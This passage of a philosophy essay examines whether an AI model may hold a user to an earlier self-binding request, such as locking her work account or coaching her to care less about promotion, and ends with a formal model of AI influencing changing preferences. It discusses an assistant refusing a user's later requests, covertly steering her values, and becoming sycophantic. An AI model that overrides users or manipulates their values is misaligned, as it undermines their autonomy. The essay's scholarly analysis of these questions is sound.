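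Verbeek contrasts Ulysses with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting and has noticed that slightly older boys don't. Mark expects to change too, but he has no reason to bind himself against it, since what is good for him at sixteen may differ from what is good for him now. Only Ulysses has grounds for distrusting his later judgment. Maya has similar grounds for distrusting the decisions she makes at ten at night with a deadline the next morning, but much weaker grounds for distrusting what she may think about her career after half a year of living differently.

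Other defenders rely less on who judges better. Van Willigenburg and Delaere (2005) argue in *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* that self-binding directives protect a patient's authenticity by upholding the guidance of her deepest concerns, the ones that make her who she is. They reject the common defense that the directives strengthen her control over herself, which treats autonomy as sovereignty, or governing oneself. Standing and Lawlor similarly propose asking which of two conflicting decisions better fits what the person finds meaningful in life.

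For Lucy the answer seems clear, because she has built a life around her research and loses it whenever she stops her medication. Maya's deepest concerns are harder to identify. After ten years at the firm, ambition may be one of them, in which case appealing to them would support the request for release. But her wish to care less about promotion might also come from something deeper, such as a sense that she has been neglecting her sister since their parents died. The assistant can't determine which is true from the calendar or the January instruction. Appealing to authenticity is also awkward when the contract covers value coaching, because the contract then protects a plan to change the concerns that were supposed to justify it.

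Standing and Lawlor make more progress with soft paternalism, the view that we may interfere with someone long enough to find out whether she knows what she is doing. In a well-known example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him in words. A soft paternalist would hold him back, find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him go if he does. A hard paternalist might still hold him back for his own good.

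Standing and Lawlor imagine a modern Ulysses on a ship with an autopilot, tied to a mast that only a controller on shore can unlock by radio. Under the spell of the song, he might still pass a test of decision-making capacity. He could say that he knows every sailor who tried to reach the Sirens has died, that this doesn't prove it impossible, and that he can't think of a better death. Standing and Lawlor think it would be extreme for the controller to release him for saying this. They conclude that we should sometimes honor contracts like his, and that the remaining question is when.

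The Ulysses example supports a much shorter contract than the one Maya asked for. The controller can release Ulysses once the ship is out of earshot, and he can then sail back if he still wants to. Standing and Lawlor accept John Stuart Mill's argument that the state shouldn't enforce agreements that permanently give up a person's future liberty, such as selling oneself into slavery. In their scheme, doctors hold the patient only until they can establish that she isn't spiralling. If Maya's assistant followed the same principle, it could keep her account locked tonight but not all summer.

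Standing and Lawlor's last argument responds to doctors who feel safer doing nothing because harming a patient is worse than letting harm happen. They agree that it usually is, but argue that a doctor who ignores a directive abandons a vulnerable patient who depends on him and asked for help in advance, and that this neglect can be as bad as doing harm. They concede that this argument alone leads to a stalemate between two wrongs. It has little force in Maya's case, because she doesn't depend on her assistant in that way and her relapse would consist of working late.

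Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, gives the most useful single condition. He asks why a person's will should lack the authority later that it had earlier. He answers that she has authority to enter a Ulysses contract only insofar as her wishes when she signs it express the values she will still hold at the later time better than her stated wishes at that time do.

The condition explains why Lucy's directive can bind her. While she refuses her pills, she still values her research and her students, and her directive serves those values better than her refusal does. The condition also explains why Mark can't bind himself at eleven, since by sixteen he won't hold the value he is trying to protect. It also seems to put the burden of proof in the right place, because someone defending a contract can't justify it by showing that the earlier values were admirable.

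### When the old values have gone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. Because of his socialist ideals, he means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thought we could understand a wife who felt bound by her promise to the young man, since he was no longer there to release her.

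The story seems to support holding Maya to her word, but the young man has to be the same person as his later self to give away the estates that self will inherit, and a different person to keep that self from releasing his wife from her promise. Parfit treated talk of successive selves as a way of describing how much a person has changed, so the Russian may be partly right on both counts. His claims to the land and to his wife's promise would then both be weakened.

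Our sympathy for the young man may also depend on what he wants. Suppose instead that a young landowner fears he will become a socialist, and makes his wife promise never to let him give the estate away. At fifty he asks her to let him help the peasants. Most readers would probably want her to agree, although the promise has the same form. If so, our reaction to the original story shows how strongly we feel about the peasants, who aren't parties to the promise, and is weak evidence about the authority of earlier selves. Maya's sister also has a claim on her, but a much smaller one than the peasants'.

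Under Franklin-Hall's condition, the young Russian has no authority over his middle-aged self if the older man has really lost his socialist ideals. He would keep some authority if the older man still believed in them and had merely grown fond of the income. The wife would have to find out which is true, and even her husband might not know.

Naylor (2026), in *Persons, Authority, and Advance Directives*, reaches a related conclusion about instructions people write for a time when they will have dementia. Naylor's principle of "Unity-Relative Autonomy" bases a person's right to govern herself on psychological unity instead of personal identity. The patient with dementia may be the same person who wrote the directive, but their minds are too weakly connected for the earlier self to govern the later one. Naylor concludes that respect for autonomy gives such directives minimal weight, but distinguishes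 autonomy from sovereignty over one's own body, which may have different implications.

Maya in January and Maya in June share memories, friends and most of their values, so her January instruction has a far stronger claim to bind her than an advance directive has to bind someone with advanced dementia. On this view, though, value coaching weakens the continuity that gives the contract its authority. The loss would be slight if the assistant changed only how much Maya cares about promotion. But if her pride in her work and her circle of friends also changed, the January instruction would have less authority over her in June than it had in February.

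### Maya asks to be released

The political economist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They have some help, because a goddess has warned them and the danger lasts only while the song is within earshot. Maya's assistant has to work from what she writes. Suppose it receives one of these messages in June:

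- **Tuesday, 9:40 p.m.** Maya has a hearing on Thursday. She writes, "Unlock my account. I've changed my mind about all of this."
- **Sunday morning.** She writes that she has thought about it for some weeks. She enjoyed her evenings at home, but she misses running difficult cases, and she has concluded that her January self undervalued that. She wants to end the arrangement.
- **Another Sunday.** She writes that her sister has moved abroad and that the evenings they used to spend together are now empty. She still cares about her sister as much as ever, and would like to work late on weekdays and save her leave for long visits.

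On Tuesday she is probably tired. If asked at breakfast what she cared about, she would likely give much the same answer as in January, so her instruction still reflects her values better than her message does. On the first Sunday she seems to have changed her mind about what matters. The instruction now reflects a judgment she no longer holds, and by Franklin-Hall's condition the assistant no longer has the authority to enforce it. On the other Sunday her values are the same, but the facts have changed, and working late now serves those values better. Verbeek's planners would reopen the question in that case too, because she has learned something she didn't know when she made the plan.

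Standing and Lawlor propose a similar way to tell a change of mind from a relapse. In one of their cases, a patient called Jack makes an appointment to cancel his contract and explains why. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend says he has stopped taking his medication, and he insists that he is fine. Standing and Lawlor think a person who had really changed his mind would normally cancel the contract before it took effect. They add a test from the bioethicist Ryan Spellecy, who looks for evidence that the person has rationally reconsidered the plan. This means examining how Jack reached his decision, including whether he holds false beliefs or ignored relevant reasons, without judging whether he decided well.

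Both tests are less reliable for Maya than for Jack. Illness makes Jack impulsive, so he is unlikely to book an appointment while spiralling. But a tired lawyer like Maya can write an orderly letter in ten minutes if she knows that orderly letters work. Some people also discover what they care about only under pressure. Maya may have gone along with the plan for months because it required no sacrifice, then learned on the night before a hearing that she couldn't bear to give the work up. Dismissing her message because of its timing would rule out that possibility.

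How certain the assistant should be depends partly on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the request is a lapse, *L* the harm of releasing her if it is, and *W* the harm of holding her if she has really changed her mind. Counting harms alone, it should hold her only if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

If a relapse would be ten times as bad for Lucy as a few days of treatment she no longer wanted, her doctors should hold her when the chance that she is spiralling is above about 9%. For Maya, an evening wrongly spent at the office and one wrongly spent at home are about equally bad, so the assistant should hold her to her earlier choice only if a lapse is more likely than not. The Tuesday message might pass that test, but neither Sunday message would. Both thresholds should be higher, because they leave out the wrong of overriding a competent person, which remains even if she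 is later glad of it.

The assistant could therefore decline on Tuesday, tell Maya when it will ask her again, and accept whatever she says on Saturday. The delay uses one of Elster's devices and makes her wait a few days at most. Before Saturday, the assistant could show her what she wrote in January. Negotiation between a person's selves is hard because they are "only sequentially present" and "cannot sit down to talk", according to a discussion of Schelling in Partisan Review (1984). A written record partly solves this, since in June Maya can at least read the reasons she gave in January and answer them. If the hearing on Thursday matters to a client who could lose a home, the assistant should unlock the account, because Maya's earlier promise to herself can't settle what she owes to someone else.

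Her two January requests deserve different answers. If the assistant keeps her work account locked for an evening, she loses an evening of work, but her opinions don't change. If it keeps coaching her to care less about promotion after she asks it to stop, it is trying to change her judgment over her objection. That objection may come from the value she asked it to weaken, but the value is still hers, and there is no evidence yet from the coaching that she would be better off without it. Her earlier consent can justify holding her to a few early evenings much more easily than it can justify changing what she values. An assistant should stop value coaching when she asks, even late on a Tuesday, since she can start again on Saturday.

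### What could hold her to it

Maya's contract also has to hold when she tries to get out of it. Partisan Review notes that law and society generally don't help people control themselves in this way. A man can't have himself locked up on a "fat farm" against his will to stop him overeating, and he can't make a binding agreement for others to end his life if he deteriorates, at least if he then pleads to live. A court is even less likely to enforce Maya's agreement with her AI assistant, so the assistant would have to rely on whatever practical means she gives it.

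Memory is the simplest way for an assistant to hold a user to an earlier decision. An assistant that remembers what she decided in January can remind her of her reasons, notice that she has asked for release on every Tuesday before a hearing, and refuse to start the discussion over. This keeps her from getting a new answer simply by opening a new conversation. But consumer assistants usually let users delete what they have stored, so she can get out of the agreement by erasing it.

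Device controls come closest to Elster's rope. If the assistant can lock her out of her email at half past six, she has fewer options, whatever she says to it. For the lock to hold, she must be unable to restore access herself, so somebody else has to have the password or the administrator's rights. If her firm has them, it has little reason to lock out a lawyer who wants to work.

With her permission, the assistant could also move money from a deposit to a charity whenever she stays late. She could still stay late by giving up the money, which makes a mistaken contract less harmful, though the savers and gym members tended to choose terms that didn't suit them.

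Maya could instead name her sister, and the assistant would send her any request for release. Her sister could then call Maya and ask what was going on. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts whether giving someone else this power is really binding oneself in Elster's sense. When a drinker hands a friend his car keys, Waldron says, no causal mechanism stops the drinker from driving home at midnight. He depends on the friend's judgment, which he doesn't control. In Waldron's example, the drinker's child falls ill at a party where everybody else is drunk or can't drive, and the friend has to decide what the drinker would have wanted. But someone who binds himself against weakness of will is trying to give up control at midnight, and a friend is a better guard than a lock because the friend can recognize an emergency.

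The assistant is somewhere between the friend and the lock. If it follows a fixed rule, such as no email after half past six, it is predictable, but it will keep her out even when her client has an emergency. If it weighs her reasons, it can tell the Sunday letters from the Tuesday message, but she can also argue with it. Ulysses' crew could not hear him plead because they had wax in their ears, but a chatbot reads every plea, and Anthropic found that Claude became sycophantic more often when users pushed back.

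The assistant's refusal binds Maya very little unless the assistant controls something outside the conversation. She can open another company's assistant on her phone, which has no record of what happened in January, and have it draft the brief. She could also cancel her subscription to the first one or work without any assistant. The refusal is a weak bond by Elster's second condition because she can still work late. Like the friends' sarcastic comments to the smoker, it only means that she will hear an objection if she does.

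The weakness also makes the refusal easier to defend. An assistant that won't help Maya tonight, while she remains free to get help elsewhere, has overridden very little. She hardly needs a theory of earlier and later selves to justify that, though she does for stronger arrangements. If her sister has the password, the deposit is large and every device Maya owns locks at half past six, she should put an end date on the contract and let both her sister and the assistant release her once she has asked twice, several days apart.

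## Does an earlier self's consent make the new values your own?

When the crew unties Ulysses after passing the Sirens, he still cares about everything he cared about when he ordered them to tie him up. The rope only kept him from acting on one desire for a while. He can judge the order by the same concerns that led him to give it, and complain if he now thinks it was foolish. Value coaching changes the concerns Maya would use to judge her decision to be coached. If it removes an ambition worth having, she is the person best placed to complain, but she will no longer think the ambition was worth having.

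Suppose that by June Maya no longer wants promotion and is glad of it. She never asked for release, so the assistant never had to refuse, and Franklin-Hall's question about when an earlier self may bind a later one doesn't come up. A friend asks whether Maya values this herself or the assistant put the value there. Maya answers that she asked for the change. Whether that is a good answer depends on what makes a value a person's own.

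Many of the relevant arguments come from work on moral responsibility, which concerns when we can praise or blame someone for what she does. Whether she is responsible for acting on a value and whether that value is her own can have different answers. In an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele, retold in De Marco's *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (2022), Carl has promised himself to give up snacks for six months. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him a resistible urge to snack about once a day, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Mele thinks Carl is as responsible for those snacks as he would be if the urges had arisen normally. We can accept this and still doubt that the urges are Carl's own.

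### Approving of what you want

In 1971 Frankfurt proposed that free will depends on how a person's desires fit together when she acts. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) gives the example of someone who wants both to exercise and to relax, and who also wants the desire to exercise to be the one that moves her. Roughly, she acts with free will if she is free to choose which desire will move her and she acts on the one she chose. Philosophers call this a structural account because it doesn't depend on how the desires arose. In later work quoted in *Moral Responsibility* (Mele, 2025), Frankfurt wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". He added that the desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology.

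Maya meets this standard in June. She wants to go home, she wants that desire to guide what she does, and she has no reservations about it. By this standard, her permission in January makes no difference to whether her new outlook is her own, since it would be just as much hers if the assistant had changed her without asking. A structural theorist can still condemn the assistant for changing her without permission. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* accepts that manipulators wrong their victims, but holds that how a person acquired her values is largely irrelevant to whether we can blame her for acting on them.

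Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* recounts Mele's best-known objection, which involves two philosophers. Ann loves her work and gives it nearly all her time, while Beth prefers a more rounded life. Their dean wants more productivity and secretly has Beth's brain altered so that her values match Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of doing so just as wholeheartedly. If we consider only what is going on in their heads, we can't say that Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's isn't, though many people would want to. Hyun's *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (1999) argues that adding further layers of approval doesn't help, because manipulation can produce a person's higher-order desires too.

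Unlike Beth, Maya already wished in January, before the coaching had affected her, that she wanted promotion less, and her desires later changed to match. This ought to reassure Maya's friend, but it is a fact about Maya's history, so Frankfurt can't count it in her favor.

Cyr defends structural accounts by pointing out that nobody chooses the character she starts with. If starting with an unchosen character made people unfree, nobody could ever become free. He illustrates this with Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Mark, whose brain damage has left him unable to feel pleasure, receives an implant modeled on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first he finds everything and everyone delightful, so doctors give him software to adjust his own tastes. He makes himself crave fruit instead of junk food, and later makes himself fall for a woman named Julia, who leaves him when she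 learns about the 4,000 men. Mark decides that everyone's tastes come from their ancestors and from chance, and that he has only had to face this more starkly than most people.

Cyr makes a good case that a person can act freely from a character she didn't choose. But starting out with an unchosen character is different from having someone replace her existing one. A child has no earlier values for her parents to override, whereas the dean removed Beth's whole way of life. Maya also had an established way of life, but it seems to matter that she asked for the change.

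### Whether she would have resisted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* distinguishes theories that consider only a person's internal features from those on which her history matters as well. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, accepts that nobody is self-made but still thinks it matters whether a person's values are her own. As Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets them out, Christman had three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire:

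- She didn't resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and wouldn't have been.
- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman later revised this to ask whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on how it arose. Killmister gives the example of someone who wants a slice of cheesecake because a hypnotist implanted the desire. If learning this would make the craving feel foreign to her, she isn't autonomous with respect to it.

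None of Christman's three conditions requires authorization. Maya's January request is good evidence that she wouldn't have resisted the coaching, but she asked for a result, and the conditions concern how that result developed. Suppose she would have objected in March if she had noticed that the assistant only ever mentioned partners' ruined holidays. Her new attitude would then fail the test, even though she asked for it. If a friend had instead talked her out of her ambition without being asked, and she had noticed this happening and not minded, the attitude would pass.

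The conditions are harder to apply to a change that reduces resistance. In February Maya might have objected to a joke about the partners that she would have laughed at in May. Christman's second condition excludes cases where something like a drug or blind rage removed the resistance. Yet Maya could be reflecting perfectly well in May, but with different values. If the assistant asks her only at the end, it will learn little about whether she would have resisted at the start.

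Killmister thinks critics of Christman exaggerate when they object that a thoroughly socialized person will approve even of the process that shaped her. Killmister replies that someone whose upbringing instilled one set of norms can compare them with her other beliefs and values, and that the norms plausibly become her own if she can reconcile them. Anyone who denies this seems to assume that a true self lies underneath, untouched by society. The reply applies well to Maya, provided the coaching has left most of her other values unchanged. She can ask whether her indifference to promotion is compatible with how she wants to treat her clients and her sister.

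Christman also wrote that, for any process thought to subvert autonomy, he could imagine a person who would autonomously want her choices formed that way. If he is right, nobody can list in advance the methods Maya couldn't authorize. Killmister finds this hard to reconcile with Christman's own condition about factors that inhibit self-reflection, which seems to rule out some methods whatever the person wants.

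### Arranging for someone to bypass you

Mele gives authorization an explicit role. In his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), a person autonomously possesses a value only if it is authentic, and it isn't authentic if she is compelled to have it. He writes "compelled*", with an asterisk, to exclude compulsion that the person arranged herself. As Killmister notes, Ulysses' crew compels him to stay on board, but only because he asked them to. She and Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, explain Mele's view in similar terms. Applied to Maya, the value is compelled* if all of the following are true:

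1. She acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as assessing and revising her values.
2. As a result, she is practically unable to shed it. She is stuck with it, and she can't bring about the conditions that would free her.
3. She neither arranged the bypassing nor carried it out herself.
4. She has no other attitudes, and had none before, that would support her identifying with the value. Attitudes that she can't shed and that came from bypassing she didn't ask for don't count.

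Beth appears to meet all four. If she had been tired of dividing her time and had asked the dean for the procedure, she wouldn't meet the third, and her devotion to philosophy wouldn't be compelled*. Mele kept a similar exemption in his later work on moral responsibility, where manipulation can excuse a person only if she didn't consent to it and isn't responsible for it.

One reason for the exemption is that Beth would have used her judgment in asking for the procedure. The surgeons would then have bypassed that judgment on her instructions. This reason is weaker if she didn't know what she was asking for. If Maya agreed in January to let the assistant filter her inbox and praise her more warmly than she deserved, she arranged both methods. But a man who asks his doctor for help losing weight hasn't arranged for the doctor to drug his coffee. Similarly, if Maya expected a series of conversations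 and the assistant secretly hid news of other lawyers' promotions, it is doubtful that she arranged the hiding.

Maya has other ways to avoid counting as compelled*. The Friday talks used her judgment, so the coaching may not have bypassed it. She might also be able to recover her ambition by working on a big trial for a month. And in January she already wished she wanted promotion less, which seems to support her identifying with the result. That wish would have kept her from counting as compelled* even if the assistant had acted without permission. Mele therefore credits Maya for wanting the change as well as for arranging it, since she could have wanted to be less ambitious without wanting an assistant to work on her.

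Passing Mele's test shows only that a value lacks one fault. Weimer points out that Mele allows for other ways a value could fail to be autonomous.

### Whether consent can cover any method

In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that nobody may change a person's values against her will, and that direct interventions undermine her self-determination even with her consent. He is writing about moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biological interventions to make people behave better, for example by making them more altruistic. He holds that a person is self-determining if she identifies with her values after considering them rationally and has the self-control to act on them. He thinks direct interventions undermine this because they bypass her reasoning and make her a passive recipient.

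Lara contrasts these interventions with methods such as cognitive therapy, which require the person's own effort. She can think about the changes as they happen, choose which to accept, and stop if she doesn't identify with them. He also thinks changes should fit coherently into a person's life story. He cites studies of patients who found it hard to adopt a new self-image after having electrodes implanted deep in their brains. Some of them became depressed.

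If this is right, Maya's consent in January can't make the new value her own, as Mele thinks it can, because she agreed only once and self-determination requires her to take part throughout. The praise she agreed to in advance would count against the value being hers, because she can't assess the praise while it is influencing her. The Friday talks would be acceptable if the assistant really let her argue back. Lara also criticizes nudges that exploit people's mental shortcuts, and warns that an AI assistant could learn from a user's past behavior and keep adjusting the choices it shows her in ways she can't see. Maya's assistant could easily do this.

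Lara himself proposes an assistant that questions its user as Socrates did and stays neutral about which values she should hold. He means it to help people make moral decisions, but its neutrality would rule out much of what Maya asked for. The assistant could help her examine whether promotion is worth caring about, but it couldn't set out to make her care less, and after six months of good questions she might care just as much. If it respected her reasoning in Lara's sense, it couldn't assure her of the particular result she wants.

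Lara's strongest objection is to methods that leave a person no chance to notice what is happening and stop it. Bypassing a person's capacities for control seems too common to be disqualifying by itself. Someone who sleeps better, for example, may become more patient without considering any reasons for patience. De Marco points out that many everyday influences probably shape our attitudes this way, so philosophers who worry about bypassing don't usually claim that it always removes responsibility.

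### When the coaching produces the approval

Maya could also point out that she approves of the change now. But the coaching may have produced her approval, which would make the change self-validating. In *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?*, Varelius (2019) asks whether such approval can still be autonomous. In his example, Kelly uses a brain-altering technique to become more creative, clever and cheerful, and expects to stay otherwise the same. The technique works, but it also changes her personality in ways she didn't foresee, and she likes her new personality. Her husband, Larry, says that she likes it only because the procedure changed her.

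The philosopher Karsten Witt takes Larry's side in a similar case. He discusses a patient whose brain stimulation treatment changed his personality and central projects and made him approve of the changes. Witt argues that the approval can't serve as informed consent because it came from the stimulation and not from the patient's rational deliberation, so it isn't his own.

Varelius uses a standard definition from medical ethics, on which an autonomous person rules herself without controlling interference from others and without limits, such as poor understanding, that prevent meaningful choice. He concedes that Kelly's original decision probably wasn't autonomous if she didn't know that her personality might change. But by the time she approves of the result, she knows exactly how she has changed, so her earlier lack of information is no reason to discount her approval.

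To answer Witt, Varelius considers Larry's own past. A few years earlier, Larry gave up junk food, took up jogging and yoga, and started sleeping at least eight hours a night. After some months he was more creative, clever and cheerful. He then noticed that his personality had also changed in ways he hadn't expected, and he accepted the changes without reservation. Diet and sleep don't affect the brain through arguments, so the change in Larry's outlook bypassed his reasoning as much as the change in Kelly's bypassed hers. Since we would normally call his approval autonomous, Varelius concludes that we should call hers autonomous too.

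Larry's change took more effort and time than Kelly's, and Lara would probably say that this gave him chances to reconsider. Varelius argues that neither difference makes Kelly's change more direct, and that slow changes can be harder to notice. Larry chose to go jogging every morning, but he never knowingly chose the new personality and realized what had happened only afterward. So the opportunity to stop isn't much use to someone who doesn't know what she might want to stop, and a coach could make it more useful by pointing out the changes along the way.

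The comparison with Larry supports Maya's case less than Kelly's. Broccoli can't aim to change what Larry cares about, but an assistant that has talked with Maya every week and chosen what to bring up has steered her toward a particular attitude. Varelius sets aside cases in which other people manipulate or pressure someone, and accepts that the person's approval may then not be autonomous. Maya's approval is more like Kelly's if the assistant kept to methods she understood, and closer to the cases he sets aside if it worked by hidden praise.

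Varelius and Witt could both be right about Maya, because Varelius is mainly asking whether a person's approval can be autonomous, and Witt whether it can justify what somebody did to her. When Maya says in June that she's glad she doesn't want promotion, that may be her own considered opinion and still not justify what the assistant did in March. The philosopher Rosemary Carter argued in 1977 that consent doesn't justify an intervention if the intervention produced the consent. Otherwise anyone could justify changing another person's values by changing them thoroughly enough. So if the assistant had coached Maya without permission, her gratitude in June couldn't make up for the fact that she hadn't asked for the coaching in January.

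Her approval can still be evidence that the change suits her, but its strength depends on how likely she would be to approve of a change that didn't. Varelius notes that people may reject their new personality after an enhancement, or remain undecided. Suppose that before hearing from Maya, we think there is a 50% chance that the change suits her. If 95% of people approve after a change that suits them and 90% approve after one that doesn't, her approval raises that probability only to about 51%. If only 40% of those it doesn't suit approve, her approval raises it to about 70%. We should therefore trust her satisfaction more if some of the assistant's other users were angry after similar coaching.

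### Agreeing to one change and getting a larger one

Suppose the coaching went further than Maya intended. She asked to care less about promotion, and nobody mentioned her interest in the law. In January a difficult point of contract law could keep her happy for a whole weekend. By June she doesn't care about promotion, but she doesn't care much about the law either. She still meets her deadlines, but she feels nothing when she wins.

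Most historical accounts allow us to judge Maya's two losses of interest separately. Christman's conditions apply to one desire at a time, and Weimer asks whether a person is autonomous in a particular area of her life. Maya's indifference to promotion may therefore be her own while her indifference to the law isn't. She would probably have resisted losing interest in the law if she had seen it coming in March, so that loss fails Christman's test. If it came from bypassing, it also falls outside Mele's exemption, because she arranged to lose only her interest in promotion. On a structural account, her January request is irrelevant, and both kinds of indifference are her own if she now wholeheartedly approves of them.

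She may not approve of both. Mele (2025) says that a person at least thinly values something if she believes it is good and is motivated toward it. Maya could lose the motivation but keep the belief, and tell her friend that the work is worth doing but she can't make herself care about it. That sounds more like exhaustion than a new set of values, and it would be hard to call it wholehearted in Frankfurt's sense. If she loses the belief too, she will probably think she used to take the law too seriously.

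The assistant might have warned Maya in January that ambition and interest in one's work are often connected. Varelius thinks a person can autonomously choose a procedure like Kelly's only if she knows at least that it may change her in unexpected ways. Such a warning would make it harder for Maya to complain about the assistant. It would do less to make the loss her own, because she would have accepted a risk without choosing the outcome, like a patient who signs a consent form that mentions nerve damage.

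How Maya lost interest in the law also matters. Perhaps the prospect of promotion was always what made her cases exciting, in which case the coaching didn't take a separate value from her. Or perhaps the assistant made promotion less attractive by telling her every week that the firm's work was pointless. She would then have lost something she valued for its own sake, and a different method might have spared it. Maya could look at work that never counted toward promotion, such as the advice she used to give tenants for free. If she loved that work in January and finds it dull now, her ambition wasn't what made it interesting.

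A change outside the permission may still become a person's own. Larry didn't choose his new personality, and few people would tell him to give it back. Maya could likewise decide she prefers caring less about the law. But that decision would have been much easier to trust in March, when the work had begun to bore her and she still minded that it did. She could then have kept one change and refused the other, as Lara thinks people should be able to. By June she no longer misses her interest in the law, so she has little reason to ask for it back.

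### Permission you don't need, and permission that isn't enough

Beth's case is the best argument that authorization is necessary. The dean's procedure bypassed her judgment, and we can suppose that nothing she cared about beforehand supported the result. Because she didn't ask for the change, her only connection to her new values is that she now has them. Whether a person asked for a change seems to matter more when the method bypasses more of their judgment and their earlier values give the result less support.

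Authorization can't be necessary for every value to be authentic. Children don't ask their parents to teach them to respect evidence or care about other people's needs, and as adults they can hardly shed these attitudes. Killmister uses this against Mele. An adult may endorse what her parents taught her, but she does so using attitudes toward reasons that they also instilled, so Mele's fourth condition doesn't keep these values from counting as inauthentic. If only authorized values were authentic, nobody would have any authentic values with which to authorize others. Maya relied on values from her childhood when she made her request in January.

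Adults also acquire values without authorizing anyone to change them, even though they, unlike young children, have an earlier self who could be asked. If Maya's sister had moved to her street in April, Maya might have come to love her evenings at home without any coaching, and no one would deny that this love was her own because she hadn't requested it.

Egan's Mark offers some support for the view that authorization is enough to make new values your own. Only he adjusts his tastes, he knows what each setting does, and he can change it back, so his taste for fruit seems to be his own. However, he is unusual in being able to see and reverse everything he does to himself, and Maya's January request gives her neither ability.

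In Mele's example, Alice is an addiction specialist who decides, after careful reflection, to make herself addicted to heroin so that she can study addiction from the inside. Later she realizes that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and judges that she should stop wanting heroin, but she can't. Mele says she is no longer autonomous with respect to the desire, even though she developed it autonomously. Weimer points out that Mele's finished account doesn't imply this. Alice's desire resulted from her own decision, so it isn't compelled*, and Mele gives no other reason to disqualify it.

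Weimer wants to add a requirement about how a person keeps a value, as well as how she acquired it. She needn't be able to drop the value at will. When Martin Luther refused to recant his religious views and reportedly said that he could do no other, his convictions were probably still his own. Weimer thinks a person's autonomy is in doubt when she can't respond to something important she has learned. He imagines another addict, who has the willpower to quit but can't think seriously about whether she should, because of what heroin has done to her. He also imagines Luther facing good evidence that someone had forged the Bible passages he relied on. If Luther couldn't take in that evidence or change his mind in response to it, we would begin to doubt that his convictions were autonomous.

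In June Maya isn't like Alice, because she doesn't want to be rid of her new attitude. She might still be like the other addict. Suppose the firm announces that partners can now work four days a week and leave at six. That bears directly on why she wanted to care less about promotion, which was that pursuing it took up so many of her evenings. If she thinks it over for a week and decides that she still prefers her life as it is, the value seems to be her own. But if she can't consider the announcement at all, and only repeats what she and the assistant used to say on Fridays, her January request doesn't make the value hers.

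## Which of a person's selves should the coach serve?

Maya and her friends can debate next summer whether her new values are her own, but the assistant has to act before then. In March she asks it to book dinner with the partner who assigns the firm's biggest cases. In January she would have wanted it to talk her out of going, and by June she may be glad of either response.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from a similar case. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it for fast food. If its training had rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfied her more than urging her to eat well, it would help her eat badly. She would end up truly satisfied, though this would have horrified her at the start. The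 researchers built a formal model of such cases and used it to compare eight rules for deciding which Alice to serve.

### A model of a person who changes

AI researchers often describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, or possible situations, and a set of actions the AI can take. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. For Maya's assistant, the state might include the date of her next hearing, the actions could be locking her account or staying silent, and a step might last a week.

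The reward function in such a model never changes, so Maya would have to score a late night at the office the same way in January and June. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, where the person also has a state of mind, written θ (theta), and each state of mind has its own reward function. An action can change the world, the person's state of mind, or both. Each reward function also covers what happens while the person is in a different state of mind. Maya's January reward function can therefore give a low score to a later time when she has been talked out of her ambition.

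States of mind here include beliefs, moods and tiredness as well as preferences, because the methods that infer a reward function from a person's feedback can't reliably tell them apart. Maya at 9:40 p.m. before a hearing may therefore count as a different self from Maya at breakfast. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single "true" reward function lies behind these selves, and expect that nobody could learn it even if it existed.

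The model judges whether an AI influenced someone by comparison with an inaction baseline, which is how her states of mind would have developed had the AI always done nothing. A policy influences her if it makes any course of development more or less likely than it would be under that baseline, whether or not anyone intended that. The baseline needn't be good for her, since Maya might become more obsessed with promotion if left alone. It can also be hard to define. For an assistant that already runs her calendar, doing nothing could mean going silent or running the calendar without ever mentioning promotion. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and advise more caution about influence where the baseline is hardest to define.

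When a person's preferences can change, the AI can still follow one policy if it is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. If no such policy exists, the problem is normatively ambiguous, meaning that somebody has to decide which states of mind to judge policies by.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy videos, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist or keep him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary state of mind. Ordinary Bob scores the videos at −100, even for times when he would be a believer, while believing Bob scores them at +100. In an appendix example that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical, doing nothing scores 10 in the original state of mind and −100 in the influenced one.

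Suppose the AI serves Bob as he is at each moment. The first videos reach ordinary Bob and score −100, and each later set reaches believing Bob and scores +100. Over *h* steps, showing videos every time scores −100 + 100 × (*h* − 1), while doing nothing scores 10 × *h*.

| Steps | Always show videos | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
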